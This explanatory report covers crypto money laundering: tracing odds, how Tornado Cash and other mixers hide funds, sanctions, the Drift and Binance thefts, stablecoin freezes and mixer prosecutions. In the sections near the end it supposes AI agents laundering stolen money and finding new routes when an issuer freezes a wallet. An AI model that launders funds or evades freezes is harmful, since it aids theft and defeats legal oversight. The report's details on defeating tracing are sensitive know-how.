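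Tracing involves guesswork, since a wallet company's many customers can look like a single owner. If a trail has five links, each 90% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the whole trail has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being right. That may justify looking more closely at someone, but not convicting them.

Stolen money also gets mixed with legitimate money. Suppose a wallet holds $900 of legitimate money and $100 of stolen money, and sends $200 to a shop. If investigators divide the payment in proportion, $20 of it is stolen. If they assume that the first money in is the first out, $100 of it is stolen if the stolen money arrived first, and none if the legitimate money did. Investigators can't tell from the ledger which rule is right.

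According to FATF, tracing tools can follow funds across several blockchains and through bridges, which take tokens on one blockchain and release equivalent tokens on another. The tools work less well on newer specialised blockchains that the main analytics products do not yet cover, and on smart contracts that pool many users' deposits.

A successful trace doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. The US Treasury has linked an address hosted by the exchange Binance to a money launderer for the Sinaloa drug cartel. The journalists' consortium ICIJ found that nearly all of the address's funding, more than $700,000, came from accounts at Coinbase. Both companies should have had customers' names on file.

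### How mixers break the trail

A custodial mixer pools many customers' coins and pays each customer back from the pool, minus a fee. The ledger shows who paid in and which addresses received money, but not which payment belongs to which customer. The operator knows this, at least for a while, and customers have to trust it to return their money and delete the records.

Police who gain access to a mixer's server may find information that the ledger lacks, even if the service never holds its customers' coins. In the US case against the founders of Samourai Wallet, FATF says Icelandic authorities obtained critical transaction data from a server in their country.

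A smart-contract mixer does not need an operator to match deposits with withdrawals. The best known is Tornado Cash, which has run on Ethereum since 2019. Each of its pools accepts deposits of one fixed size, such as 1 ether. When a user makes a deposit, their software creates a secret and gives the contract a scrambled version of it. The user can later withdraw to a different address with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they know the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one. The contract also records a one-time code so that nobody can withdraw the same deposit twice.

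If a pool has received n equal deposits from n different people, and an observer knows nothing else, the chance of correctly guessing which deposit funded a given withdrawal is 1/n. With 200 deposits, it is 0.5%.

In practice the investigator's odds are often better. Suppose other clues have already matched m of the n deposits with withdrawals, and one person made d of the rest. The chance that an unmatched withdrawal belongs to that person is then d/(n − m). If investigators have matched 120 of the 200 deposits and one thief made 60 of the other 80, the chance is 60/80, or 75%. How well a mixer hides a user depends on its other users, and a thief with a very large sum to hide may make most of the deposits.

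### Matching deposits with withdrawals

*Tutela* (2022) describes a tool that identifies mixer addresses that may belong to the same user, partly by comparing their activity across pools. If one address makes three deposits in the 1-ether pool and four in the 10-ether pool, and another makes exactly the same numbers of withdrawals from those pools, the tool links the two. To reduce false matches, it ignores addresses with fewer than three transactions or with activity in only one pool. It also requires the deposits to fall within one 24-hour window and the withdrawals within another.

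*Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (2025) applied three tests on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon:

- whether the same address appears on both sides of the mixer
- whether transfers outside the mixer connect a depositor with a recipient
- whether deposits and withdrawals match if the first money in is the first out

Reused addresses gave the most matches on Ethereum, which suggests that many users there skipped the basic precaution of withdrawing to a new address. Linking addresses through other transfers worked especially well on Polygon. Results from the first-in-first-out test varied with pool size, and on BNB Smart Chain the test matched more withdrawals from the larger pools.

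These tests differ a lot in strength. An address used for both a deposit and a withdrawal is very strong evidence of a link, but first-in-first-out matching assumes that users withdraw in the order they deposited, which they don't have to do. Nobody outside the mixer has a list of which deposits and withdrawals truly belong together, so the researchers can count matches but can't directly measure how many are correct.

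### Tornado Cash before, during and after sanctions

The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, alleging that it had laundered more than $7 billion. Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025 after losing in a federal appeals court. The contracts kept running throughout because nobody could switch them off, so the period shows how much a legal threat can do on its own.

Sanctions on the mixer Tornado Cash greatly reduced its use. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) found a sharp and lasting fall in activity across three blockchains. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, examined all 293,472 deposits in the mixer's 19 Ethereum pools and found that nine in ten deposits stopped within two months. TRM Labs' *The TOP Takeover* tracked Tornado Cash's share of all crypto mixing.

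| | Before sanctions | Under sanctions | After their removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all mixing (TRM Labs) | About 59% at its peak in mid-2022 | About 16% | Over 40% by late 2025 |
| Deposits on Ethereum (Bitquery) | The earlier record | Down about 90% within two months | 6.2% above the earlier record |
| Number of depositors (Bitquery) | The level used for comparison | | About a third lower |

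If Bitquery's last two comparisons cover similar periods, the average depositor now puts in nearly 60% more than before (1.062 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 1.59). Because more money is coming from fewer people, the mixer hides its users less well than the deposit total suggests.

The fall in Tornado Cash's use does not mean that money laundering fell as much. NewsBTC, reporting on Cambridge research, says mixing as a whole dropped by 45%, much less than Tornado Cash did, and that the sanctions mainly deterred law-abiding users while criminals found other routes. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that mixing also moved to cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, and that those networks accounted for nearly half of the volume by 2025.

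By that year, 95% of the money entering mixers came from unlabelled wallets, and direct deposits from exchanges had almost vanished. This is weaker evidence of crime than it may seem, because an honest customer who expects an exchange to object to a mixer can withdraw to an unlabelled wallet first.

On 23 July 2026, users deposited about $57 million in ether into Tornado Cash, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026). The Drift thief, whose case is discussed below, deposited $44 million of it, or 77%, in under two hours. Older deposits in the pools gave the thief some cover, but with so little other money coming in that day, anyone watching for large withdrawals over the following weeks had an obvious suspect.

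### How much crypto is criminal?

*Crypto Money Laundering* (Jiang, 2026) cites two very different estimates, a Chainalysis figure of less than 1% of blockchain transactions and an academic figure of 23%.

The two figures measure different things. The academic estimate, from *Sex, Drugs, and Bitcoin* (2019) by Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš, covers only bitcoin up to 2017. The researchers inferred which unlabelled users were probably criminals from how they behaved. Chainalysis counts money reaching addresses it has already linked to crime, so its totals are minimums that rise as it labels more addresses. This is partly why it gave a range of $40 billion to $51.3 billion for 2024. Jiang points out that both methods may miss crimes nobody has detected.

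The total volume used to calculate the criminal share is also unreliable. If $1 in every $100 transferred is criminal, the share is 1%. But if $50 of that $100 comes from wallets paying themselves, as many x402 wallets did, the criminal share of real activity is 2%.

Chainalysis estimated that criminals laundered $22.2 billion in crypto in 2023, down from $31.5 billion in 2022. About 60% of the laundered funds went to centralised exchanges, which can hold customer records, and 13% went to DeFi. These shares cover only the money that Chainalysis could trace, and untraced money may have gone elsewhere. None of these estimates counts AI agents separately.

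### The Drift and KelpDAO thefts

On 1 April 2026, thieves took about $285 million in roughly 12 minutes from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. FATF says they used social engineering (deceiving people) to obtain transactions that the platform's keyholders had signed in advance. They also exploited the removal of a safeguard that would have delayed such transactions. Then they used their own invented token as collateral, and the platform accepted it at an inflated value and let them take real assets in return.

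The 12 minutes followed long preparation. Drift blamed a six-month intelligence operation by a group connected with North Korea, Gizmodo (2026) reported. The attackers had passed money through Tornado Cash, a mixer, in mid-March, but TRM Labs and Elliptic still pieced together the sequence of events.

More than $230 million of the stolen money was in USDC, and the thieves moved it from Solana to Ethereum over a bridge run by Circle, the coin's issuer. The Block's *Drift says $280M exploit tied to 'sophisticated' admin takeover* quotes the blockchain investigator ZachXBT as saying that Circle had six hours to freeze the money and did nothing. If so, Circle's decision not to freeze the money mattered more than the speed of the theft.

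Later that month Tether, which issues USDT, put up $127.5 million in loans and grants to help Drift recover, according to Fortune (2026). This was new money equal to about 45% of the loss, and the thieves kept what they had taken.

KelpDAO, another DeFi service, lost about $292 million the same month. It relied on a bridge in which a single verifier confirmed that messages from another blockchain were genuine. Thieves got false messages past the verifier and drained the funds. About $75 million, or 26%, was frozen. The thieves laundered the rest through THORChain, a decentralised network for swapping coins on one blockchain for coins on another. The swaps made the money harder to trace, and no issuer can freeze bitcoin once a thief has received it.

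The FBI later attributed the KelpDAO theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. Naming the group is useful for sanctions and for warning exchanges, but it does not bring any individual to trial.

FATF writes that the two thefts made up about 76% of annual losses from crypto hacks, but the figure comes from TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026), which covers only the period up to April. The 76% figure implies total losses of about $760 million in those months, and a single theft in October was more than eight times that total.

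### How an issuer freezes a stablecoin

The issuer freezes an address by signing a transaction that adds it to the list of blocked addresses in the token's contract. The freeze takes effect once the network processes that transaction.

Some contracts also let the issuer destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to the victim, or move the frozen tokens without the holder's signature. A freeze by itself only keeps the tokens from moving, and the victim gets nothing back until the issuer uses one of these powers or the holder cooperates.

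An issuer may be able to control only the tokens in its own contract. If a bridge locks up the original tokens and issues substitutes on another blockchain, the issuer can freeze the originals but usually not the substitutes. Freezing the originals would also hurt everyone else who holds the substitutes. FATF lists control over such cross-chain movements as a difficulty for issuers.

Before the October theft, Tether had frozen far more money than Circle. BlockEden.xyz's *The FATF Stablecoin Paradox* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells blockchain services, puts the early 2026 totals at $3.3 billion across 7,268 addresses for Tether and $110 million for Circle. These amounts don't show how much of the money was criminal or how much reached victims. Tether also has more coins in circulation, which accounts for some of the difference.

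### When an issuer has to freeze

Sanctions law requires US companies to block the property of people and organisations on the Treasury's list. The GENIUS Act also requires stablecoin issuers to have the technical ability to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of their coins, and to obey lawful orders to do so. An order must come from a court or an authorised federal agency, identify the coins or accounts with reasonable particularity, and be open to review or appeal. Foreign issuers must also be able to comply if they want US exchanges to offer their coins.

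The Act does not require the order to name the owner. A blockchain address would probably be specific enough, so a court could have an agent's coins frozen without anyone knowing whose agent it was. The April proposal from FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office would fill in the details. FATF recommends that other countries also require issuers to have such controls.

A duty to obey orders does not require an issuer to act before it receives one. According to ThreatCluster's *Circle's USDC Freezing Policy Under Scrutiny After $285M Drift Protocol Exploit*, Circle said after the Drift theft that it freezes USDC only when the law requires it. The GENIUS Act alone would not have changed the outcome unless a court or agency had issued an order within those six hours.

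Waiting for an order does not prevent mistakes either. Days before the Drift theft, Circle had frozen 16 wallets in connection with a US civil case. CryptoSlate's *Circle under fire as $230M in stolen USDC flows unblocked* (2026) describes the accounts as legitimate. Outsiders could not check the grounds for the freeze because the case was sealed. Circle looked too quick in that case and too slow after the Drift theft, but its policy of waiting for an order is defensible. If it froze money whenever anyone online alleged a theft, it would sometimes freeze the wrong person's money, and people could easily hurt a competitor with a false report.

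A better remedy is to make official orders faster. Requests for evidence from another country can take far longer than a theft. FATF suggests that police and supervisors agree on emergency freezing procedures in advance and use Interpol's secure network to contact authorities in an issuer's home country. The Hong Kong police already run a system for stopping crypto payments quickly.

### The Binance theft in October 2026

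The largest crypto theft on record tested these arrangements on 29 October, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. They emptied wallets on ten blockchains, mostly within about 20 minutes, according to Reuters' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026). The FBI blamed TraderTraitor for the theft.

The stablecoin issuers froze funds quickly this time. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), citing TRM Labs, reports that Tether froze $971 million in USDT 37 minutes after the main theft and that Circle froze $823 million in USDC three minutes later. Tether's total later reached nearly $1.57 billion, and Circle froze more than seven times as much in this episode as in all previous years combined.

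The US Secret Service said that within minutes it was working with the industry and the Justice Department to identify and freeze stolen coins. That may explain why Circle acted much faster than in April. A theft from the largest exchange also gets more attention than one from a small platform.

The thieves still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, which no issuer could freeze. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-written news item, reports that the security council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, did take 8,425 ether from an address linked to the theft. The council temporarily changed the network's software so that it could move the coins, worth about $19 million that day, without the thief's key. Ethereum itself has no such council, so how hard stolen ether is to seize depends on which network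 holds it.

About $3 billion, nearly half the total, was frozen or at least located within days. Getting it back has been much slower. Binance received its first recovered money on 2 December, 34 days after the theft, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026). BitGo, which issues the stablecoin USD1, used its control over the coin's contract to move $27.8 million, or 0.4% of the loss, from a thief's wallet to Binance.

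Binance has obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion from courts in Abu Dhabi, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. The order can bind issuers, exchanges and people within the courts' reach, but it cannot stop the Bitcoin network from accepting a valid signature.

### 12,000 wallets without an AI agent

The laundering after the Binance theft shows how quickly automation can already move stolen money. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that Elliptic counted about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains and 40,000 transactions, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. That rate works out to 3,456 new wallets a day.

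The FBI published a list of the thieves' addresses and asked exchanges, DeFi services and blockchain node operators to block them, Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. At that speed, a fixed list goes out of date within a minute. Elliptic warned that a wallet that passes a check today can receive stolen funds hours later. The warning suits Elliptic's business, since it sells continuous screening, but the conclusion follows from the numbers.

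Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought the laundering was probably automated with human oversight, not done by an AI agent. Chainalysis similarly described procedures prepared in advance that ran whenever a wallet received money or a market had enough buyers. Money launderers can therefore already move funds quickly through thousands of wallets without AI agents. They can use ordinary scripts, which run faster than a language model that has to generate a response for each transfer.

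Cost isn't much of an obstacle either. The network fee for an x402 payment on Base is roughly a quarter of a cent. At that rate, 40,000 transactions would cost about $100. Fees on Ethereum itself are higher, but they would still be trivial compared with $6.3 billion.

### What an agent might change

If an issuer froze one wallet or a service refused a transfer, an agent could look for another way to move the money without waiting for a person, while a script would follow its fixed plan. This might matter most for small crimes. Someone who steals $400 can't pay a professional $500 to hide it, but might pay $5 for an agent's time. North Korean thieves can afford specialists. According to Michael Barnhart, a researcher quoted by Greig, TraderTraitor quickly hands its stolen coins to Chinese launderers in return for a lump sum or a percentage.

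This is a forecast, and so far there is much less evidence for it than for the scripts. Analytics companies count wallets and transfers on a public ledger, so anyone with the addresses can check their counts. Their views about who controls the wallets rest partly on private labels, although the FBI agreed with them in the Binance case. Predictions about AI deserve more caution. The head of a payments company told Reuters after the theft that AI can find weaknesses faster than people can fix them. That may well be true, but Binance's first findings pointed to an engineer's hacked laptop, and later ones to further points of entry, not to an AI system.

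An agent also has to work with the same public record as everyone else. A new wallet has to be funded from somewhere, and that transfer stays on the ledger permanently. An agent cannot erase a careless transfer, and if investigators identify an exchange account or seize a server in 2030, they can use it to reinterpret payments from 2026. Regular timing can also reveal that software is making the transfers. Elliptic noticed the Binance launderers' automation partly because the intervals looked programmed.

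Agents may leave evidence that scripts don't. If an agent sends requests to a commercial AI model, the model's provider may have records of the agent's instructions and of the account that paid for the requests. An agent that runs an open model on its operator's own hardware leaves no such records.

Payments between agents can't yet hide large sums well. The Drift thief put $44 million through Tornado Cash in under two hours. All the x402 payments on Base over 280 days, including the fake ones, came to $44.1 million. Hiding that much among agents' one-cent purchases would roughly double the total. A few hundred dollars would be far harder to notice, and few police forces would spend a week tracing it.

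An agent's principal may be easier to find than a North Korean hacker because most principals want to use the money, and many bought the first coins at an exchange under their own names. If an issuer freezes the agent's wallet by mistake, the principal also has a reason to come forward and prove ownership, but a criminal principal can abandon the coins and stay hidden.

Tracing leads to an arrest only when police can reach the person it identifies. The TraderTraitor hackers work for a government that will not hand them over. US prosecutors have had more success against people who built and ran mixers.

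## Prosecutions over mixers and what they say about who runs software

Between 2021 and 2025, US prosecutors won guilty pleas or jury convictions against people behind four mixers: Helix, Bitcoin Fog, Samourai Wallet and Tornado Cash. Helix and Bitcoin Fog held their customers' coins. The developers of Samourai Wallet and Tornado Cash, which did not, argued that they had only written software for other people to use. Someone who launches an AI agent to move strangers' money could make the same argument.

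### The crime of unlicensed money transmission

All four cases involved section 1960 of the federal criminal code. It provides up to five years in prison for anyone who knowingly runs, manages, directs or owns all or part of an "unlicensed money transmitting business". A money transmitting business breaks this law if any of the following is true:

- It lacks a state licence where state law makes that a crime, whether or not the defendant knew it needed one.
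- It has not registered with FinCEN as the law requires.
- It moves money that the defendant knows comes from a crime, or that is meant to support one.

The name of the offence is misleading, because a business with every licence it needs can still be guilty of knowingly moving criminal money. A licence would therefore not have been a defence to the charge that went to trial in the Tornado Cash case. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) still sensibly stressed that developers should ask lawyers whether they need a licence.

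Prosecutors often add a charge of conspiracy to launder money. To convict, they must prove that the defendant agreed with someone else to carry out transactions with criminal proceeds, for instance to hide where the money came from. The maximum sentence is 20 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Finds Russian-Swedish Operator of Bitcoin Fog Guilty*.

### Helix and Bitcoin Fog

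Larry Harmon ran the mixer Helix from 2014 to 2017 on the darknet, a set of websites reachable only through anonymising software. Helix charged a 2.5% fee. It handled 354,468 bitcoin, worth about $311 million at the time, according to the indictment as summarised in the 2020 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *United States v. Harmon*. Harmon had advertised coins that had "never been to the darknet before", and AlphaBay, a market for drugs and guns, recommended mixing to its customers and linked to Helix.

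Harmon asked the court to dismiss the licensing and registration charges, arguing that Helix only gave users their own bitcoin back. Chief Judge Beryl Howell refused. She held that bitcoin counts as money under the District of Columbia's licensing law, and that Helix was a money transmitting business because its core business was receiving customers' bitcoin and sending it to another location or person. On this reading, a mixer transmits money even when the sender and the recipient are the same customer.

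Harmon pleaded guilty in 2021 to conspiring to launder money, cooperated with prosecutors, and received a three-year sentence in 2024. Investigators had seized a device that stored his bitcoin, but his brother Gary used Harmon's credentials to recreate the wallets elsewhere and took about 712 bitcoin. Police who seize an AI agent's server could lose the money the same way if anyone has another copy of the wallet's key.

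The Bitcoin Fog trial was mostly about whether Roman Sterlingov, a citizen of Russia and Sweden, ran the service, which he denied. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of 'Bitcoin Fog' Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison*, the mixer moved well over 1.2 million bitcoin, worth nearly $400 million at the time, between October 2011 and April 2021. Investigators found exchange accounts in Sterlingov's real name and traced most of the crypto in them to Bitcoin Fog. The site's advertising offered help to people with "real problems for the law".

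The department says most of the coins came from darknet markets, but the direct deposits it counted from those markets came to about 487,000 bitcoin, or at most 41% of the total. They were worth $55 million when customers made them, about 14% of the total value. The share is smaller by value because bitcoin was cheaper, on average, when those deposits were made. The count leaves out any coins from the markets that passed through another wallet first.

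In March 2024 a jury convicted Sterlingov of money laundering and unlicensed transmission, and a judge later sentenced him to 12 and a half years. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the appeals court in Washington has since upheld the conviction, finding the tracing evidence reliable enough and the case sufficiently connected to the city. The appeal hearing had focused mainly on that connection, according to The Rage, a news site sympathetic to the defence. An agent that takes customers from anywhere on the internet could likewise expose its operator to trial in a city the operator has never visited.

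### Samourai Wallet

Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill built Samourai Wallet, a phone app whose users kept their own private keys. Its Whirlpool feature combined several users' coins in one bitcoin transaction, and each user signed for their own share. Whirlpool relied on the company's server to match the users and assemble the transaction, but the server could not move anyone's coins by itself.

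In April 2024 prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Prosecutors said the service had handled more than $2 billion, including over $100 million in criminal proceeds, and had earned several million dollars in fees. They also cited the founders' own messages, quoting Rodriguez's description of mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin" and saying Hill had recommended Whirlpool on a darknet forum to someone who wanted to clean dirty coins.

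The defence also had unusually good evidence from FinCEN, whose staff told prosecutors in August 2023, before the charges, that Samourai's lack of custody strongly suggested it was not a money services business. Prosecutors disclosed the conversation in 2025 and said the staff had given only an informal opinion.

No jury weighed that evidence, because Rodriguez and Hill pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to run a business that knowingly transmitted criminal proceeds. Prosecutors did not pursue the laundering charge. Rodriguez received five years, the maximum, and Hill received four. The pleas do little to settle whether the law requires control of customers' money, because defendants facing up to 25 years on two charges have a strong reason to accept a maximum of five.

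### The Tornado Cash sanctions and the Van Loon ruling

Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev founded Tornado Cash. In 2020 they gave up the power to change its main smart contracts, which made the contracts immutable. But the service around the contracts still needed people. It had a website, a token called TORN, and "relayers", who submitted users' withdrawals for a fee.

The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, citing in particular its use by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation. The sanctions prohibited Americans from dealing with it. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains that they also covered the website's address and associated wallet addresses. Six users sued and lost in the district court, but won on appeal in the Fifth Circuit in November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

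The appeals court reasoned as follows:

1. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest.
2. In its ordinary meaning, property is something "capable of being owned". According to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code*, the court held that the district judge should not have given special weight to the Treasury's own, broader definition.
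3. An owner can keep other people out. Nobody can stop anyone from using the immutable contracts, so nobody owns them.
4. The contracts are therefore not property, and the Treasury cannot block them under this law.

The ruling is narrower than a rule that code can't be sanctioned. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that many decentralised services keep some control over their software, so the court's reasoning would not seem to protect them. It also doesn't protect people. The Treasury sanctioned Semenov personally in 2023 and kept him on its list when it removed Tornado Cash in March 2025.

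When the Treasury lifted its sanctions on the mixer, it cited its review of "novel legal and policy issues" and did not concede that the sanctions had been unlawful. Lifting them also ended a similar lawsuit in the Eleventh Circuit appeals court, according to Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers*. The Fifth Circuit's decision is therefore the only appeals ruling on the point, and courts outside that circuit don't have to follow it.

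### The Dutch case against Alexey Pertsev

Dutch police arrested Pertsev in Amsterdam two days after the US announced the sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. He was released under supervision in February 2025 to await his appeal.

Pertsev argued that he had written privacy software and could not stop criminals from using it. The court answered that Tornado Cash worked as its makers had designed it, so they were responsible for how it operated. They had combined powerful tools for hiding money with almost no means of identifying users, and had kept developing the service as reports of thefts mounted.

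Dutch prosecutors had to prove that Pertsev intentionally helped hide the origin of criminal money, but not that he ran a money transmitting business. Under Dutch law, intent includes knowingly accepting a considerable chance that something will happen.

In *Van Loon*, the Fifth Circuit decided whether anyone owned the Tornado Cash contracts in 2022, while the Dutch court decided whether a person was responsible for building and releasing them. The rulings are compatible because a person can be responsible for releasing something they can no longer control. It is unclear how far the Dutch reasoning extends, since encrypted messaging also works as its makers designed it when criminals use it. The Dutch court relied heavily on its view that Tornado Cash existed to conceal money, which a higher court could reject.

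### Roman Storm's trial

US prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions, and run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Semenov is still at large. In May 2025, two months before Storm's trial, prosecutors dropped the claim that Tornado Cash should have registered with FinCEN. The jury still had to decide whether Tornado Cash was a money transmitting business and whether Storm knew it was moving criminal money.

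Prosecutors concentrated on the founders' actions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, they created the main features, paid for essential infrastructure, promoted the service and cashed out more than $12 million in profits. The department says Storm personally knew of thefts whose proceeds, totaling over $1 billion, passed through the mixer. The proceeds included hundreds of millions of dollars from the hack of Ronin, a network used by an online game. The service continued to move that money after the FBI had publicly blamed the Lazarus Group for the hack.

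Storm's lawyers presented the mixer Tornado Cash as a privacy tool with lawful uses and compared it to an app for disappearing messages. They said most of the money had nothing to do with crime, and argued that knowing some users are criminals is different from agreeing to help them.

The prosecution's own figure of $1 billion in criminal proceeds is consistent with the claim that most of the money was legitimate. The Treasury had put laundering at $7 billion, but that was close to the total users had deposited by then, so $1 billion would be about a seventh of deposits. Section 1960 sets no minimum share, however, so a service that handles mostly legitimate money can still break the law if its operator knowingly transmits criminal proceeds.

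Foley & Lardner report that the two sides also disputed the service's safeguards. Its website began blocking sanctioned addresses in 2022, but a thief could move stolen ether to a fresh address and deposit it from there. The founders could have done more with the website, though users could still have reached the contracts without it.

The website went offline at the same time as the sanctions frightened lawful users away, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed to the 90% fall in deposits. Still, the fall suggests that the people around an unstoppable contract can strongly affect how much it is used.

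On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business but could not agree on the laundering and sanctions charges, as Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025) confirms from the verdict form. Prosecutors can try those two charges again because a deadlock is not an acquittal.

Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to overturn the conviction. She has said that "the stability of the [guilty] verdict" is in question, according to Foley & Lardner. In August 2026 the retrial was postponed to 26 April 2027, and Storm's request was still undecided. If the judge acquits him, prosecutors can appeal, because a higher court could restore the jury's verdict without a new trial.

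### Does the crime require control of the money?

Storm's appeal, if there is one, will probably turn on whether someone can transmit money without ever controlling it.

Developers argue that they are not money transmitters if their software never receives the money, because FinCEN's definition requires a transmitter to accept value before sending it on. They also cite FinCEN's 2019 guidance, which exempts suppliers of anonymising software and sets out a test of independent control. According to Foley & Lardner, the market generally believed before Storm's indictment that non-custodial services did not have to register. Developers add that criminal law should give fair warning, and that it is unfair to prosecute someone for following a regulator's published guidance.

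Prosecutors reply that section 1960 has its own definition, which covers transferring funds for the public "by any and all means" and does not mention control. In their view, the control test in the 2019 guidance applies to wallet firms, not mixers. They told the court in Storm's case that a frying pan transfers heat to food without controlling it. They also argue that if the law applied only to people who hold keys, a professional launderer could avoid it by designing a service in which every customer signs.

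Judge Failla sided with the prosecutors in 2024, when she refused to dismiss the charges. The Second Circuit, the appeals court above hers, has since read the statute broadly in another case. Mustafa Goklu met people in person and gave them cash for their bitcoin. He exchanged about $130,000 with an undercover agent, and continued even after the agent said the bitcoin came from drug sales. As Harris (2026) explains in *Second Circuit Affirms Broad Interpretation Of Federal Money Transmitter Laws*, the court held that the money had moved to "another location" because it went from a crypto wallet to the physical world, although the whole exchange took place in Goklu's car.

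The Goklu ruling helps prosecutors less than its broad language suggests. Goklu received the bitcoin and handed over the cash himself, so the court did not have to decide whether control is necessary.

The frying pan comparison is also weak. It would make internet providers and the computers that maintain the ledger count as transmitters, since they too help money move without controlling it. The requirements that a transmitter be a business and know the money is criminal would protect most of them, but that protection would depend heavily on what prosecutors can prove about a person's state of mind. The developers' position is strongest for someone who publishes code and has no further role, and weaker for someone like Rodriguez, whose company ran a server that arranged each mix for a fee.

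### The Justice Department's change of policy

On 7 April 2025 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, told federal prosecutors to stop "regulation by prosecution" in crypto. He told them not to pursue exchanges, mixers and wallet makers for what their users did, or for unwittingly breaking regulations. They could still charge people who used crypto to commit other crimes. Prosecutors narrowed the case against Storm the following month.

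Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's criminal division, went further in a speech on 21 August, two weeks after the Storm verdict. He said prosecutors would charge a failure to get a licence or register only if the defendant knew of the legal duty and wilfully ignored it. They would also bring no new charges of transmitting criminal money where the software is truly decentralised, only automates transactions between users, and gives no third party custody and control of the users' assets.

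Failure to register can still be prosecuted, so Foley & Lardner go too far in concluding that it is now "effectively decriminalized". The statute has not changed, and Galeotti's policy still allows charges against someone who deliberately breaks a rule they know about. States can also enforce their own licensing laws. The policy did not save Storm, because it limited only new charges.

A policy can also change before the deadline for bringing charges, which is generally five years after a federal crime. Someone who runs an unlawful mixer in December 2026 could therefore face charges until December 2031, almost three years after the next president takes office.

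### Bills to protect developers

Only Congress can give developers lasting protection. Its main proposal is the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, which would exempt developers and service providers from money transmitter rules if they cannot move users' assets on their own. The House included a version in the CLARITY Act. A separate House bill, the Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act, would amend section 1960 to cover only people who control customers' money.

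Supporters say these bills would write into law what FinCEN told developers in 2019. In January 2026, the top Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, objected to including such protection in the Senate's crypto bill. They feared it would weaken a law that prosecutors use against people who knowingly move criminal money.

The four mixer cases give some support to both sides. A control requirement would have made no difference to Harmon or Sterlingov, whose services held customers' coins. It would have given Storm, Rodriguez and Hill a strong defence to the charge they were convicted of. Prosecutors could still have pursued the laundering charge, which carries a longer sentence, but they would have had to prove an agreement to launder, and Storm's jury deadlocked on that charge.

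The CLARITY Act has been stuck since the Senate vote in September. PYMNTS's *Crypto's DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026) reports that the industry now hopes the SEC and the derivatives regulator, the CFTC, will answer the questions Congress left open. Neither agency can amend section 1960 or stop the Justice Department from enforcing it. Bills not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

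### What the defendants did

| Mixer | Who could move customers' coins? | Evidence about the defendants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | The operator | Ran the site, charged 2.5%, advertised clean coins | Harmon pleaded guilty; three years |
| Bitcoin Fog | The operator | Took fees that investigators traced to accounts in his name | A jury convicted Sterlingov; 12 and a half years |
| Samourai Wallet | Only the customers | Ran the server, charged fees, courted criminal users | Both founders pleaded guilty; five and four years |
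| Tornado Cash (US) | Only the customers | Paid for infrastructure, promoted the service, profited, knew of thefts | Storm convicted on one charge; two deadlocked |
| Tornado Cash (Netherlands) | Only the customers | Built and maintained the service despite reports of thefts | Pertsev convicted; 64 months, under appeal |

In every case the evidence was mostly about what the defendants did and knew. Prosecutors showed that they ran a website or server, collected money, looked for customers and knew where some of the funds came from. The design of the code mattered much less in the criminal cases than in the sanctions, where the Treasury was trying to block the contracts themselves. Rodriguez and Hill never had a customer's key, yet they received longer sentences than Harmon, who had controlled $311 million in customers' coins but helped the prosecutors.

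These five cases are a biased sample of developers, because prosecutors choose defendants with incriminating messages and large profits and rarely announce the cases they decline to bring. The cases are good evidence that giving up the keys does not protect someone who keeps running the business. They are much weaker evidence about a developer who published a mixer, earned nothing from it and never promoted it, because none of these defendants fits that description.

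### Launching an agent that runs a mixer

Suppose a developer launches an AI agent that accepts stablecoins from strangers, passes them through a series of wallets and pays them out to new addresses. In its first month, 300 customers send $1,000 each. The agent charges 2% and sends the developer the $6,000 in fees.

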